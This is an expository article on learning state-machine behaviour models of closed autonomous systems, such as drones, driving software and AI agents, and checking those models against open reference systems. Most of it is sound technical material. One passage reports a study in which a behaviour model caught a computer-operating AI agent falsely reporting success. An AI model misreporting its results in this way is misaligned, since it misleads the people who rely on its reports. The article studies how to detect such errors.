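# Validating learned behaviour models of black-box autonomous systems against a reference system that can be inspected

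## What a behaviour model of a closed system is, and why it needs a reference

A behaviour model describes how a system responds to inputs, but not how it works inside. For software that controls a machine, the model is usually a state machine, which consists of a finite set of conditions the system can be in and a rule that gives the response and the next condition for each combination of condition and input. An engineer who has the source code or the design documents can write such a model directly. Without them, the engineer can still obtain a learned model by feeding the system inputs, recording the outputs, and having an algorithm infer a state machine that fits the record.

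Edward Moore posed the problem of inferring a state machine from outside in 1956. *Model Learning* (Vaandrager, 2017) reviews later work on it, including a study of a smartcard reader for internet banking. A team built a Lego robot to press the reader's keys, and from the key presses and responses they learned a four-state machine that exposed a security flaw. The machine they learned from the new version had three states and no flaw.

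Anyone can confirm a flaw found in a learned model by replaying the inputs on the device. A finding of no flaw is less certain because it depends on the model being complete, and a learned model may lack a state that the device has. When the code is closed, nobody can inspect it for missing states. People can instead run the same learning method on a comparable system with open code, where the right answer is available, and see how close the method gets. It is less clear how much this tells them about the closed system.

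### What makes a system opaque

An *opaque system* is one whose internal logic the person studying it can neither inspect nor modify. A *reference system* is a comparable system whose internal logic is accessible, so researchers can use it to check a learned model or the method that produced it. Whether a system is opaque depends on who is studying it. For example, an autopilot can be opaque to its buyer even though the firm that wrote it can inspect and modify the source code.

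Some systems are closed because their hardware is sealed, as with bank cards and card readers. Software components often come without source code and with sparse or outdated documentation, as Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019) note in a survey also titled *Model Learning*. Sometimes the user has the whole program on disk but no permission to reverse-engineer it.

Under the European Union's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), anyone with the right to use a copy of a program may observe, study or test how it functions while running it, and a contract term that forbids this is void. The directive allows decompiling without the owner's consent only where it is indispensable for making an independently created program work with other programs. According to the IP Helpdesk's *Breaking down software and borrowing clothing patterns* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice has since ruled that a lawful purchaser may also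 decompile a program to correct errors that affect its functioning, as far as that is strictly necessary. Checking a learned model against the code appears to fit neither ground, so a lawful user in the EU is free to collect a program's inputs and outputs but may have no right to examine the logic that connects them.

Under the EU AI Act's market-surveillance rules, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 74*, even public authorities can get the source code of a high-risk AI system only on a reasoned request. They must need the code to assess whether the system conforms to the law, and they must first have exhausted testing and auditing based on the provider's data and documentation, or found these insufficient.

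Little is public about AI agents, which are programs that pursue a goal over many steps by calling software tools. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for information on 30 widely used agents and found none for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Access to an agent's code might not explain much of its behaviour either, because a language model makes the decisions. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) argue that the complexity of these decisions makes writing a behaviour model by hand infeasible in practice, so they learn one from recorded runs.

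### Who wants such a model

Testers want a behaviour model because a test needs some idea of correct behaviour. Sharma, Mittal and Hu (2026), in *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples*, recorded three successful runs of an agent that operates a computer through its screen. They merged the runs into a graph, kept only the states that every route to success passes through, and used the resulting model to judge 25 further runs. The model separated passing from failing runs without an error, while the agent's own reports of success or failure were right 82.2% of the time. The benchmark was small and synthetic, and most of the failures came from one missing software extension. The model was also much worse at explaining failures, correctly attributing one of three agent mistakes and eight of eleven product bugs. Still, three recordings were enough to catch an agent falsely reporting success.

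Integrators, who build products from other firms' components, have a related need. Ali and colleagues list integration testing of such components among the main uses of learned models, along with checking whether a new version has introduced faults. Often a specification exists but is incomplete. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (Ayoughi, Jodat and colleagues, 2026) studies a commercial system that monitors network traffic for attacks and reports one of five states, from "Safe" to "Alert". The written requirements covered only three of the states, so engineers had to learn from recorded runs how the system reacts for the other two.

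Regulators have a growing number of these systems to judge. In June 2026 a United Nations forum approved the first global rules for fully driverless vehicles, including a shared method for validating the vehicles (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules are based on a safety case, a structured argument that the manufacturer must supply (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). An authority that wanted to check this argument independently, without the code, would rely on the vehicle's behaviour.

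Incident investigators sometimes need only a single transition of a behaviour model. In March 2025 a Velos V3, a helicopter-type drone, fell to the ground in Wales and burned. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch compared the recorded flight modes with the commands. According to its report, *Velos V3* (2026), the modes had followed the expected pilot and autopilot commands until one changed without any input from the pilot, while 10 of 12 data channels jumped to values that the control unit cannot send. To test whether the radio link had dropped out, the manufacturer deliberately cut it, and the system held the last known value on every channel until the link came back. In the accident the values had changed, so the investigators judged interference more likely than a full loss of connection.

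### States, outputs and equivalence

A second drone crash that month shows why a list of inputs and responses is not enough. The AAIB (2025) found that a Phoenix Wings Orca had taken off while a safety pilot's hand controller was still in the "disarm" position. When the aircraft later came within range of that controller, a software bug caused the motors to lose power. Coming within range of a controller can be harmless or cause a crash, depending on how the switch was set earlier, so a model needs states to record that history.

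The standard formal object is the *Mealy machine*. In Vaandrager's definition it is a tuple

$$M = (I, O, Q, q_0, \delta, \lambda)$$

where $I$ is a finite set of inputs, $O$ a finite set of outputs, $Q$ a finite set of states and $q_0$ the state in which the machine starts. The transition function $\delta: Q \times I \to Q$ gives the next state, and the output function $\lambda: Q \times I \to O$ gives the output. Since both are functions, each input in each state has exactly one output and one next state, with no room for chance. (A *Moore machine*, the variant that Ayoughi and colleagues learn, attaches outputs to states instead of to transitions.)

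To get the response to a whole sequence, take the output for the first input, move to the next state and carry on from there. For an input $i$ followed by a sequence $\sigma$,

$$\lambda(q, i\sigma) = \lambda(q, i)\,\lambda(\delta(q, i), \sigma)$$

and the empty sequence gives empty output. Two machines are *equivalent* if, each starting from its own initial state, they give the same outputs for every possible input sequence. An input sequence on which their outputs differ is a *counterexample*, and one is enough to refute equivalence.

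Only outputs matter under this definition. Two machines with different numbers of states can be equivalent, and so can two programs that share no code. Even a perfect behaviour model is therefore not a reconstruction of the software.

### A drone with three states

Drone autopilots suit this treatment because their designers already think in states. The two big open-source autopilots, PX4 and ArduPilot, both use a finite-state machine to manage flight modes. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes PX4's, and *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* (2025) describes ArduPilot's. According to *Mission (Im)Possible* (2026), modes change either because an operator sends a command or because a safety condition forces a switch, such as a return to the launch point when the battery runs low.

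All calculations from here on use a mode manager cut down to the minimum. It has three states, G (ground), F (flying) and R (returning), and starts in G. Its inputs are the commands t (take off) and d (land) and the safety condition b (low battery). Each cell gives the output and then the next state.

| State | t (take off) | d (land) | b (low battery) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **G** (ground) | climb → F | none → G | none → G |
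| **F** (flying) | none → F | descend → G | turn → R |
| **R** (returning) | refuse → R | descend → G | none → R |

The sequence t, b, t produces "climb", "turn", "refuse". The command t gives two different outputs because the low-battery signal in between changed the state. But landing looks the same from F and from R, so anyone who only lands the drone after a low-battery signal will never learn that R exists.

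Real autopilots have more modes than the small example, and their descents take time. Applications also often run their own mission-level state machine on top of the autopilot's, so errors can arise at more than one level. But the example's returning state matters in practice, because operators would like to know beforehand which inputs a drone accepts and which it ignores while returning. According to an operator's account to the AAIB (2025), a DJI Avata 2 was returning with a low-battery indication in November 2024 when it pitched up, stopped responding to control inputs and flew into a spectator stand.

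Suppose that a learning algorithm, given too few runs, produces a model with only two states, "ground" and "airborne". In the airborne state, b gives "turn" and leaves the state unchanged, while t and d work as they do in F. This model is wrong, but the error is hard to catch. The model predicts the drone's outputs correctly for all 12 input sequences of length one or two, and for 25 of the 27 sequences of length three. It fails only on t, b, t, where its last output is "none" and the drone's is "refuse", and on t, b, b, where its last output is "turn" and the drone's is "none".

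### What the comparison can and cannot reach

The table shows that the two-state model has lost R, but no such table is available for an opaque system. Testers can compare the learned model only with observations of the system, not with its internal logic. Because any test campaign is finite, agreement so far does not rule out a counterexample that nobody has tried.

Work on AI agents shows that a model can fit observed behaviour closely without recovering the machine that produced it. Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, built state machines from recorded runs in twelve public datasets. The machines had between 7 and 43 states and could replay almost completely runs that had not been used to build them. Cho and colleagues state, however, that they recover a summary of the observed runs and "not the generating automaton". Their method merges all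 points in the runs that follow the same kind of action, so the number of states is always the number of action types plus one. Each state therefore records only the type of action the agent has just taken, and the model loses anything that depends on earlier events. If the same method were applied to the drone's inputs, a low-battery signal on the ground would lead to the same state as one in the air.

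Plambeck, Salamati and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Probabilistic Evaluation of Logic Properties with PAC-Confidence on Mealy Machines*, say that engineers do not use learned automata to verify safety partly because nothing guarantees that the automata are correct. Ayoughi and colleagues do something close to this when they check requirements on a learned model once its accuracy on unseen runs passes a threshold that the user sets. This is sensible, but the verdict is about the model and applies to the system only as far as the model is correct.

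A reference system supplies the missing table, though for a different system. It is easy to slide from one to the other, so it helps to keep three claims apart:

1. The learned model of the reference system matches the reference system.
2. The learning method recovers correct models of this kind of system.
3. The learned model of the opaque system matches the opaque system.

Anyone who has the reference's true state machine can settle claim 1 outright, because both machines are finite and open to inspection. Claim 2 is a generalisation, so one success supports it a little and successes on varied references support it more, provided that "this kind of system" is defined clearly enough to apply to new cases. Claim 3 is the one that testers, integrators, regulators and investigators care about, and it concerns a different model from the one in claim 1, learned from a different system's outputs.

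Claim 1 can be true and claim 3 false even when the two systems look alike. Suppose the reference is the drone in the table, and a method recovers its three states exactly. The opaque system is a rival drone that behaves identically except that, while returning, it obeys the fifth take-off command in a row instead of refusing it. The shortest sequence that distinguishes the two drones is t, b and then t five times, which is one of 2,187 sequences of length seven. If the method tests only sequences of up to six commands, it will produce the same three-state model for both drones. That model is correct for the reference but wrong for the rival, and the result on the reference does not reveal the error.

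Investigators first choose a reference system and extract its true state machine, the *reference machine*, from its code, design or internal logs. They then choose the interface, the set of inputs and outputs that the learner may use, which the opaque system must also offer. Next, they learn a model of the reference system as if it were closed, using no inside knowledge, either by choosing inputs themselves (active learning) or from recorded runs (passive learning). They compare this model with the reference machine for exact equivalence, including on versions in which they have planted hidden behaviour, and where the two agree only in part, they measure the extent of the agreement. They then apply the same method to the opaque system and run test sequences on it to look for counterexamples. Finally, they argue from the result on the reference system, together with those tests, to a conclusion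 about the opaque system.

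## Choosing a reference system and extracting its true state machine

A reference system must be open enough to inspection that someone can write down its true state machine. It must also be similar enough to the black-box system that a learning method's success on the reference is evidence that the method will work on the black box, but the systems that are easiest to inspect are often the least similar.

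### Kinds of reference

The reference system that most closely matches a black-box product is the product itself, opened for a study. In *Applying Automata Learning to Embedded Control Software*, Smeenk, Moerman and colleagues (2015) learned a model of a printer controller whose design they could also read. Findings from such a study need little extrapolation to the product, but the maker must consent, and the next release may be closed again.

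An earlier version of the product is the next best reference, if the maker allows it to be inspected. In an industrial study, Schuts, Hooman and Vaandrager applied model learning and equivalence checking to an old control component and its replacement to find differences between them. Such differences make an old version weaker as a reference, since it lacks any mode that the new release added.

Researchers without the maker's help usually choose an open-source counterpart as the reference system. *LLM-Assisted Dynamic Threat Analysis for Attacker-Reachable Software Weaknesses in Autonomous Vehicles* (Haque, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) lists the main driving software by access: Waymo's, Tesla's and Mobileye's are proprietary, while Autoware, Baidu's Apollo and comma.ai's openpilot are open. PX4 and ArduPilot are open-source options for drones. Anyone can download these open programs, modify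 them and run them in simulation. But different people wrote them, so researchers have to argue that the program they choose is similar to the opaque system.

Public benchmark machines need no extraction. The Automata Wiki has offered state machines of real protocols and embedded systems since 2019, and *Benchmarks for Automata Learning and Conformance Testing* (Neider, Smetsers and colleagues, 2019) describes the collection. However, a program that simulates a benchmark file has no delays, lost messages or failed resets, so it tests the learning algorithm but not the connection to a real system.

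Researchers can also build a synthetic machine with whatever features they want to test. *Output-decomposed Learning of Mealy Machines* (2024) used one with 10,000 states, assembled from small machines so that its separate outputs needed only 95 states in total. The paper's algorithm was expected to do well on this machine because it exploits that structure. Such a test cannot show that real systems have the same structure. The maintainers of the Automata Wiki warn that algorithms often perform "radically different" on random machines and on real ones.

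For most closed products, an open-source counterpart will have to provide the main evidence. Testing a method on benchmarks and synthetic machines first can rule out a bad one with little effort.

### What should match

The task matters most, because it largely determines which modes exist. Haque and colleagues put openpilot at Level 2, where a human driver must supervise, and Waymo's software at Level 4, where the car drives itself within set limits. A Level 2 system can hand control back to the driver, but a robotaxi with nobody at the wheel needs its own way of stopping safely. Using openpilot as the reference for a robotaxi would not test whether the learning method can detect such stopping modes. Autoware, at Level 3–4, would be a better choice. For Tesla's system, which Haque and colleagues also put at Level 2, openpilot is a closer match.

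The reference should also have the same inputs and outputs as the black-box system. If it lacks a command, the validation can't test states that only that command can reach. PX4 and ArduPilot both accept commands over MAVLink, a messaging protocol for drones. The hardware can be closely matched too. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes three quadcopters that had identical frames, motors, batteries and speed controllers and took commands through the same interface. They differed only in their autopilot firmware and source of navigation data.

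However, two systems that share a command format can interpret the same command differently. *Mission (Im)Possible* reports 11 cases in which PX4 or ArduPilot departs from the MAVLink specification. One involves the command to circle for a set time. The specification uses the fourth parameter to set how the drone leaves the circle, but PX4 converts it into a heading. An experimenter who assumed that both systems followed the specification could mistake this for a difference in their mode logic.

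The number of modes affects how hard a system is to learn. A method that recovers three states may run out of time on thirty, and testing it on a three-state reference would not reveal this. State counts are comparable only under the same abstraction, the mapping from real signals to symbols. Ayoughi and colleagues learned two models of their network monitor from the same runs, dividing the traffic volume into the same number of intervals. The model had 3 states when the interval boundaries were placed where the monitor's state tended to change, and 290 when the intervals were of equal width.

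A learner can miss whole states if its tests end before the system's timers expire. *Transformation- and Pattern-based State Machine Mining from Embedded C Code* (Grosche, Igel and Spinczyk, 2020) gives the example of a device driver that sends a request to another chip and gives up if the expected response doesn't arrive within 100 milliseconds. A learner that finished every test sequence in less time would never observe the driver giving up, but it could still score perfectly on a reference system without timers.

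The reference system can also run in a different setting from the black-box system. According to *Open-Source Autonomous Driving System Analysis and Multi-Disciplinary Hardware-in-the-Loop Research Paradigm* (2026), limited access to real hardware constrains the use of Apollo and Autoware, so a study may have to run its reference in simulation. *AutonomyLens* (Agrawal, Garapati and Zhang, 2026) lists wind gusts, GPS dropouts and communication delays among the disturbances to a real drone's control. A simulation that leaves these out will make the learning method look more reliable than it is.

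Finally, the reference system should have the same mix of hand-written and learned components as the black-box system. A method's success on hand-written mode logic is no evidence that it can describe a neural network, which may have no small set of states to find.

### Getting the machine out of the system

Extraction is easiest where the developers drew the state machine themselves. The open vehicle-control software described in TUM's *System module* includes a separate Simulink model of the state machine that manages startup, driving and emergencies. Extraction is harder for Autoware, where Haque and colleagues found 1,375 candidate decision rules in 185 packages, 1,161 of them in planning. These rules are conditions in the code, and someone would still have to work out which ones define states. A study would do better to use one module as its reference than the whole of Autoware.

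Tools can do part of this work. Programmers often write a state machine as a variable that holds the current state, with a block of code for each value. Grosche and colleagues built a tool that first rewrites a program into a standard form, so that different ways of writing the same test look the same. It then searches for code that compares and changes such a variable, and extracts the states, transitions and conditions. Of 100 state machines in industrial automotive code, it recovered 74 completely and 8 in part. Fortz, Ghassemi and colleagues (2026) note in *A research agenda for active automata learning* that libraries and third-party components often limit this kind of analysis.

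Language models can also draft a state machine from source code. *Generating Software Architecture Description from Source Code using Reverse Engineering* (2025) compared such drafts with the true diagrams and counted both missing and invented elements. The drafts for several components of a simulated coffee machine and dishwasher closely matched the true diagrams, but others were too incomplete to describe the behaviour.

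A person reading the code can trace parts of it that a tool can't, but this is slow. *Reverse Engineering and Control-Aware Security Analysis of the ArduPilot UAV Framework* used this approach and found ArduPilot's internal architecture poorly documented.

The remaining option is to run the reference system in simulation and log its internal mode variable. The choice of variable matters. PX4's *VehicleStatus (UORB message)*, for example, has separate fields for the active mode and the mode the user selected, and the two can differ when a safety function takes over. In the drone example, logging only the user's selection would miss R, which the drone enters without a command.

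Logs also show only the transitions that happened during the recorded runs. As Grosche and colleagues point out, adding logging code changes execution times and can make the system miss real-time deadlines. Logs are most useful for checking a state machine derived from the code.

### Flattening statecharts and merging states

The model extracted from the code or the design is rarely a Mealy machine. Many designers draw statecharts, in which a state can contain other states and a transition can have a *guard*, a condition that must hold before the system takes the transition. *Flattening* converts a statechart into an ordinary state machine by treating each combination of innermost state and variable values as a separate state.

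Suppose, for this illustration only, that the maker of the example drone adds a rule that after any low-battery signal, the drone refuses to take off until somebody restarts it. The statechart places F and R inside a larger state, "airborne", with a single landing transition from "airborne" to G. A counter $n$ starts at 0 and rises by one with each low-battery signal, up to 2, because the developers want to record repeated warnings. Take-off from G now has a guard, so the drone climbs if $n = 0$ and otherwise refuses.

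Flattening copies the landing transition to both F and R and pairs each of the three states with each of the three values of $n$. Only six of these nine combinations can occur. The drone cannot be in F with $n$ above 0, because a low-battery signal moves it to R in flight and prevents takeoff on the ground. It also cannot be in R with $n = 0$. In the table, G1 means G with $n = 1$, and so on.

| State | t (take off) | d (land) | b (low battery) |
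|---|---|---|---|
| **G0** | climb → F0 | none → G0 | none → G1 |
| **F0** | none → F0 | descend → G0 | turn → R1 |
| **G1** | refuse → G1 | none → G1 | none → G2 |
| **G2** | refuse → G2 | none → G2 | none → G2 |
| **R1** | refuse → R1 | descend → G1 | none → R2 |
| **R2** | refuse → R2 | descend → G2 | none → R2 |

G1 and G2 have different names and different values of $n$, but nobody could tell them apart from outside. Formally, two states $q$ and $q'$ behave alike if

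$$\lambda(q, \sigma) = \lambda(q', \sigma) \quad \text{for every input sequence } \sigma$$

*Minimisation* removes unreachable states and merges those that behave alike. A simple procedure first groups the states that give the same output for each single input, which here gives {G0}, {F0}, {G1, G2} and {R1, R2}. It then splits any group in which the same input takes two members to different groups, and repeats this until no group needs splitting. None of these four groups needs splitting (landing, for example, takes R1 to G1 and R2 to G2, which are in the same group), so the minimised machine has four states.

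A learner can distinguish states only by their outputs, so it should find these four. Fortz and colleagues describe the underlying principle that two input sequences are equivalent exactly when the system's observable behaviour after them is the same. A perfect learned model would therefore appear to be missing two states when compared with the six in the table, and to have one too many when compared with the three in the diagram or the three values of a logged mode variable.

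Timers add states in the same way. The device driver that Grosche and colleagues describe has four named states and checks for a timeout every 10 milliseconds. If the learner's inputs include this clock tick, the minimised machine has 22 states. Each of the two waiting states becomes ten, because the driver's later behaviour depends on how long it has already waited, while the idle and timed-out states remain one each.

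Data values also have to be limited to a fixed range before flattening, and the range can change the number of states. In the Automata Wiki's collection, a simple login procedure has 9 states when its data values run from 0 to 1, and 243 when they run from 0 to 10. A model of the biometric passport has 4 states in both cases. The learned model and the reference machine therefore need the same range.

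Code and diagrams often leave out some of the responses that a Mealy machine must have. For circuits with missing transitions, the Automata Wiki offers versions in which the circuit stays in the same state and versions in which it moves to a crash state. Someone with a running reference system can send the missing input and see what happens instead of relying on a convention.

### When the reference machine is wrong

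The extraction can go wrong at any of these steps. If the learned model is right and the reference machine is wrong, the comparison produces a counterexample, and running it on the reference system shows which of the two is wrong. A mistake that both share is more dangerous because it produces no counterexample.

A misleading name can cause such a shared mistake. *Don't use SSC "engaged" state as enabled*, a correction to an open driving program, fixes code that took the "engaged" state of a vehicle-control component to mean that the car was driving autonomously. The state apparently meant that the system was still engaging, and the code should have checked for "active" instead. The component normally moves on to "active" within a frame or two, so the mistake matters only if it gets stuck in "engaged". Someone who misread the name in the same way might build the reference machine and define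 the learner's outputs on that reading. The reference and learned machines would then both treat the two conditions as one, and they would agree perfectly. It helps to have different people extract the reference machine and define the interface.

Language models often misread autopilot code. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, language-model agents looked for logic flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot, tested suspected flaws in simulation and reported 147 potential flaws. Two experts rejected 40 of them. In some of these, the agents had overlooked a check elsewhere in the code or combined paths that could never be active together. A reference state machine based on such a misreading would contain transitions that the system does not have.

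Documentation may describe what the developers intended rather than what the system does. The specification says that a PX4 drone should stop and hold its position when it receives a pause command. *Mission (Im)Possible* describes a timing fault that can make the drone switch to its Hold mode while still flying towards the next waypoint. A state machine based on the specification would be wrong here but would still match a log of the mode variable, because the fault shows only in the drone's movement. Since the fault depends on timing, the same commands may produce different results in different runs, which a deterministic Mealy machine cannot represent.

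A published benchmark may be wrong about the device it describes. The Automata Wiki warns that its bank-card models, which researchers learned from real cards, "might be incorrect". It also has two models of the newer internet-banking card reader that use eight inputs. The one labelled "random" has 11 states, and the one labelled "W-method", after a systematic way of choosing tests, has 8. All machines in the collection are minimal, so if both models use the same eight inputs, their different state counts mean that they are not equivalent and at least one is wrong about the reader. Such an error does not affect a study that simulates the model file, because the file is then the reference system, but it would matter if someone took the results as evidence about card readers.

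### References with neural components

openpilot shows how much the word "accessible" can cover. *A Hierarchical Test Platform for Vision Language Model (VLM)-Integrated Real-World Autonomous Driving* (2025) presents it as an example of end-to-end driving, in which a neural network goes from sensor data to control outputs. But it also has ordinary mode logic. *comma.ai openpilot Codebase Analysis* lists an engagement state machine with five states (disabled, pre-enabled, enabled, soft-disabling and overriding) alongside two neural network files. On the device that connects openpilot to the car, according to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a separate variable determines whether control messages may be sent at all.

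Anyone can extract a reference machine from the five-state logic. Anyone can also download and run the networks, but their files contain numerical weights and no list of states. For a neural component, "accessible logic" means that researchers can run it on any input, reset it, repeat a run exactly and record its internal values. This is far more access than an opaque system allows, but it does not give them a true state machine to compare with the learned model. They therefore cannot determine whether the learned model is equivalent to the component and have to rely on tests.

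One way around this is to restrict the reference to the hand-written part and treat the network's outputs as inputs to it, but the result then applies only to that part. In the quadcopter flights described earlier, a language model gave the commands and a safety layer enforced a permitted area, a height limit and a speed limit. Two runs failed because the language model aborted them, once after the safety layer had refused a target and once after the drone's state had changed between the model's turns. A reference machine could include the refusal, because fixed rules produced it, but not the abort that followed.

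The state machines that Cho and colleagues extracted from recorded runs of AI agents are themselves learned models. Using one as the reference machine would only test whether a second learning method gives the same result as the first.

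## Defining inputs and outputs that the opaque system also offers

A learning algorithm works with a short list of symbols, such as t, d and b in the drone example. A real drone receives radio messages and sensor readings and responds with more messages and movement, so a connecting program has to translate between these and the symbols. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (2021), a study of communication protocols, describes the usual arrangement, in which the learner builds a string of abstract symbols and the connecting program turns them into concrete messages. The system is reset before each string.

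Whoever writes the connecting program decides which inputs the learner can send, which outputs it can see, how the system gets back to its initial state, how long to wait for a response, and how numbers become symbols. These decisions make up the interface, which limits what any learner can find and affects whether success on the reference system is relevant to the opaque one.

### The equal-access rule

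The learner should interact with the reference system only in ways that the opaque system also allows. If testers can only send an opaque drone MAVLink commands and watch how it moves, the learner should be limited to doing the same with the reference drone.

This rule is easy to break by accident when the reference system is open. *Mission (Im)Possible* explains that PX4's software modules publish messages under named topics and other modules subscribe to them, so one outside command sets off a chain of internal messages before the motors respond. Researchers who run PX4 can read the whole chain. They may use it to extract the reference machine, but a learner that also reads it has information nobody can get from a closed drone.

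Ayoughi and colleagues sort learning methods by the access they need. White-box methods need the source code, grey-box methods need some internal information, such as selected variables or logs, and black-box methods need only inputs and outputs. If a method needed grey-box access to succeed on the reference system, nobody can apply it to an opaque system.

The rule covers knowledge of the reference system as well as connections to it. Suppose an engineer reads the system's code, sees which inputs matter, and leaves the rest out of the learner's alphabet. The learner then exchanges only ordinary messages with the system, but its alphabet was still chosen using inside information.

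### Choosing inputs and outputs

The drone in the example itself detects a low battery, the input b. In simulation, a tester can produce b by lowering the simulated battery level. On the opaque drone, producing b may require a nearly empty battery or a laboratory power supply in place of the battery. If nobody can do this safely, the equal-access rule removes b from the alphabet for both drones.

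Leaving b out of the input alphabet changes the correct model. With only t and d, the drone never enters R, and a perfect learner finds a two-state machine consisting of G and F. This machine is equivalent to the reference machine restricted to the same two inputs, so the comparison would show a perfect match without testing the returning state. Any report of the result should therefore include the input alphabet.

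One symbol can also stand for many messages. According to *Mission (Im)Possible*, an operator uploads a mission as a series of messages, which the autopilot stores and later executes in order. If "upload mission" is a single symbol, the learner cannot discover what happens when an upload stops halfway. Programs that fly PX4 in OFFBOARD mode pose a similar problem. They stream target positions, speeds or attitudes at high frequency, according to *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, so someone has to decide how much of the stream counts as one input.

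Outputs need as much care as inputs. Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025), in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, learned a Mealy machine of a simulated human driver following another car. The input was the time gap to the car in front, divided into four levels, and the learned machine had 13 states. Each output combined the acceleration the simulated driver chose with a list of the internal rules that had fired in making that choice.

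A closed driving program would expose only the acceleration, which can reduce the number of states in the learned model. In an excerpt from the learning table of Hajnorouzi and colleagues, the same input leads to zero acceleration in two different situations, but five rules fired in one and four in the other, so the list of rules immediately separates them. A learner given only accelerations would need another input to tell them apart. In this case, a different time gap did so by producing accelerations of 0 and 2. Where no such input exists, the two states merge and the machine has fewer than 13 states. Hajnorouzi and colleagues describe their setup as grey-box, which suited their purpose of designing driver assistance. To serve as evidence about opaque systems, the model would have to be learned again from accelerations alone.

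### Resetting the system

A learner compares the outputs of many input sequences, so the sequences must all start from the same state. *Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (2019) notes that experimenters often reset the system before each sequence, for example by restarting a simulator. Restarting a physical drone takes longer, and a learner may need thousands of sequences. Resets can be impractical even in simulation. Faghihi (2026), in *Statistical Machine Learning for Automata-Based Modelling of Simulink Autopilot System*, learned from recorded runs partly because active learning would have required resetting the model and running a complete simulation for every query.

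Ordinary inputs can sometimes replace a restart. *Fingerprinting and Analysis of Bluetooth Devices with Automata Learning* (2022) describes a setup that resets devices through normal Bluetooth messages because a hard reset after each query would be tedious. If the device does not respond, the connecting program retries a fixed number of times and then stops. Some devices stopped announcing that they were available for a connection, which interfered with this kind of reset.

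Landing can serve as a reset for the ordinary three-state drone, because d leads to G from every state. It fails on the variant from the previous section, which refuses to take off after any low-battery signal until somebody restarts it. Suppose the learner sends t and the drone climbs. The learner lands it, sends t and b, lands it again as a reset, and sends t once more. This time the drone refuses. The same sequence, t, has produced two different outputs, so the drone appears to behave randomly although it is deterministic. Checking the reset only on the three-state drone would not reveal this problem, so the reset has to be checked on the opaque system too.

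Some algorithms work without a reset. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) describes an approach by Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire that uses a *homing sequence*, a fixed series of inputs whose outputs show which state the system is in afterwards. *Active Inference of Extended Finite State Machine Models with Registers and Guards* (Groz, Vega and colleagues, 2026) extends this with an algorithm that also handles stored data, such as the amount of money in a vending machine. In the paper's worked example, the algorithm was given only the machine's interface at the start, and it needed one unbroken run of 47 steps and two counterexamples.

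Learning without a reset requires assuming that every state can be reached from every other, because the learner cannot return to a state that the system has left for good. The drone with the take-off lock violates this assumption. After a low-battery signal on the ground, t always gives "refuse" and the other two inputs always give "none". If b came first, a learner without a reset would conclude that the drone has a single state and never flies.

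### Waiting for a response

The output "none" means that nothing happened before the connecting program stopped waiting. If the program stops too early, it can assign outputs to the wrong inputs. For example, it might send t, record "none" because the drone is slow to respond, then send b and record the late "climb". On another run, the drone responds in time and the program records "climb", then "turn", for the same inputs. The drone's behaviour again appears random to the learner.

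*An Automated Blackbox Noncompliance Checker for QUIC Server Implementations* (2025) reports this problem with servers for QUIC, an internet transport protocol. The study set a minimum waiting time for each implementation so that no responses were lost, and also allowed a wait ten times as long. Trying further waiting times slowed learning and revealed no additional states.

The minimum differs between implementations. A simulated reference drone, for example, may respond much faster than a real one. Testers should therefore reuse the procedure for finding the minimum rather than the value. Including a long wait as a separate input also lets the learner detect timers, such as the 100-millisecond limit in the device driver described earlier.

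Response time can also be an output. Dengler, Apel and Hermanns (2025), in *Automata Learning*, extended Mealy machines with a random delay on each transition. Two states can then give the same outputs for every input sequence but differ in how quickly they respond. They count as one state if the interface ignores timing and as two if it includes timing, so the reference machine must follow the same convention. Measuring delays also takes a lot of testing, because the learner must go through each transition many times and frequent resets keep most of its visits near the initial state.

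### A lane-change manager learned with inside knowledge

*Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software* (Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues, 2022) shows how much knowledge of a system's internals can go into defining an alphabet. The researchers studied a module in a self-driving program that was still under development. A planner sends this module a request for a left lane change, a right lane change or no change. The module tracks the manoeuvre's progress and sends commands to a second planner, which calculates the path. The module's developers had written it in MATLAB as a state machine with seven states, and the researchers could read the code.

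The module's decisions also depended on calls to other parts of the program. The researchers replaced ten of these calls with true-or-false inputs, so that the learner supplied the answers that the other parts would have given. Each combination of inputs became one symbol, or "event", which gave

$$3 \times 2^{10} = 3{,}072$$

events. The researchers then wrote down, in terms of the module's internal variables, the conditions under which each event could occur. They discarded events whose conditions could never hold, which left 1,536.

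Testers of a closed car could not have taken either step. They cannot set the answer to an internal function call, so they would have to arrange traffic that leads to that answer, and some of the 1,024 combinations of answers may not correspond to any possible traffic. They also cannot read internal variables to rule out half of the events.

Even with this help, the standard active-learning algorithm L\* ran out of memory. L\* chooses input sequences and builds a model from the resulting outputs. The longest attempt took 13 hours and about 500,000 queries and produced a partial model with eight states. A second implementation of L\*, from the open-source library LearnLib, also failed, so the first implementation was probably not the cause.

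The size of the alphabet explains much of the difficulty. If the longest counterexample is about as long as the number of states, the number of queries that L\* needs grows in the worst case with

$$|\Sigma| \times |Q|^3$$

where $|\Sigma|$ is the number of events and $|Q|$ the number of states. For 1,536 events and six states this comes to about 330,000. The estimate leaves out the search for counterexamples, in which the number of test sequences also grows quickly with the alphabet.

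Selvaraj and colleagues therefore used what they knew about the module to shrink the alphabet. Some of the true-or-false inputs affected only one state, and combining these reduced the ten inputs to six and the alphabet to 192 events. L\* still ran out of memory. The researchers then studied the decision logic and found that the module used only four combinations of the six inputs. Two true-or-false inputs can represent four combinations, so they reduced the alphabet to $3 \times 2^2 = 12$ events, and L\* succeeded.

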